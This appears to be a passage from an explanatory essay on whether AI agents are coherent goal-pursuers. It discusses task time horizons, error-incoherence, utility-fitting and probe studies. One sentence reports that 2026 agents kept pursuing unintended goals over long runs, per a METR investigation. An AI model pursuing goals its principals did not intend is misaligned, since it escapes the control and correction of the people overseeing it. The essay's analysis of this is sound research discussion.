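Even so, the growth is hard to explain unless agents have become much better at keeping to a task. Suppose an agent has a fixed chance, for every minute of human work, of making a mistake it never corrects. A horizon of 3.5 minutes then implies an 18% chance per minute, and a horizon of 16 hours implies 0.07%. Real agents also notice and repair mistakes, which is a sign that something keeps returning them to the task. Agents in 2026 also kept pursuing goals that nobody had intended throughout long runs,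 as METR found when it investigated OpenAI's agents that August.

An agent's time horizon can grow even as variance accounts for a larger share of its error. The horizon depends on how often the agent fails, while error-incoherence depends on whether it fails consistently on the same tasks. For example, two agents with the same horizon both succeed in half of their attempts at tasks of that length. If one succeeds half the time on every task, its error-incoherence on those tasks is 0.5. If the other always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its error-incoherence is 0.

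### Consistent scores and hidden mechanisms

The delivery robots show how little we can learn about mechanism from such scores. After someone moves the lamps, the light-follower drives to the blank wall every time, so its errors are all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. A depot-seeker with a loose wheel that reaches the depot in 90% of attempts has an error-incoherence of 0.9. By this measure the light-follower is more coherent, even though it is a bundle of two crude heuristics and the depot-seeker is a planner with a single goal.

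A good utility fit is equally ambiguous, because many learned associations with words like "asteroid" and "flat" could produce the same stable ranking as one stored scale of value. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's utilities from its activations, and in larger models the probes predicted the model's choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. But a probe doesn't show that the model uses the information when it chooses.

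The studies seem to conflict mostly because they measure different things. A model can rank 500 outcomes consistently on average, give scattered answers to hard physics questions and still stop measuring blocks too early. But researchers do disagree about future models. Mazeika and colleagues expect larger models to act more like utility maximizers, while Hägele and colleagues doubt that scale alone will make them coherent. Researchers could test this by fitting a utility function to a model's answers and checking whether the function predicts what the same model does in long tasks that require it to act on those preferences.
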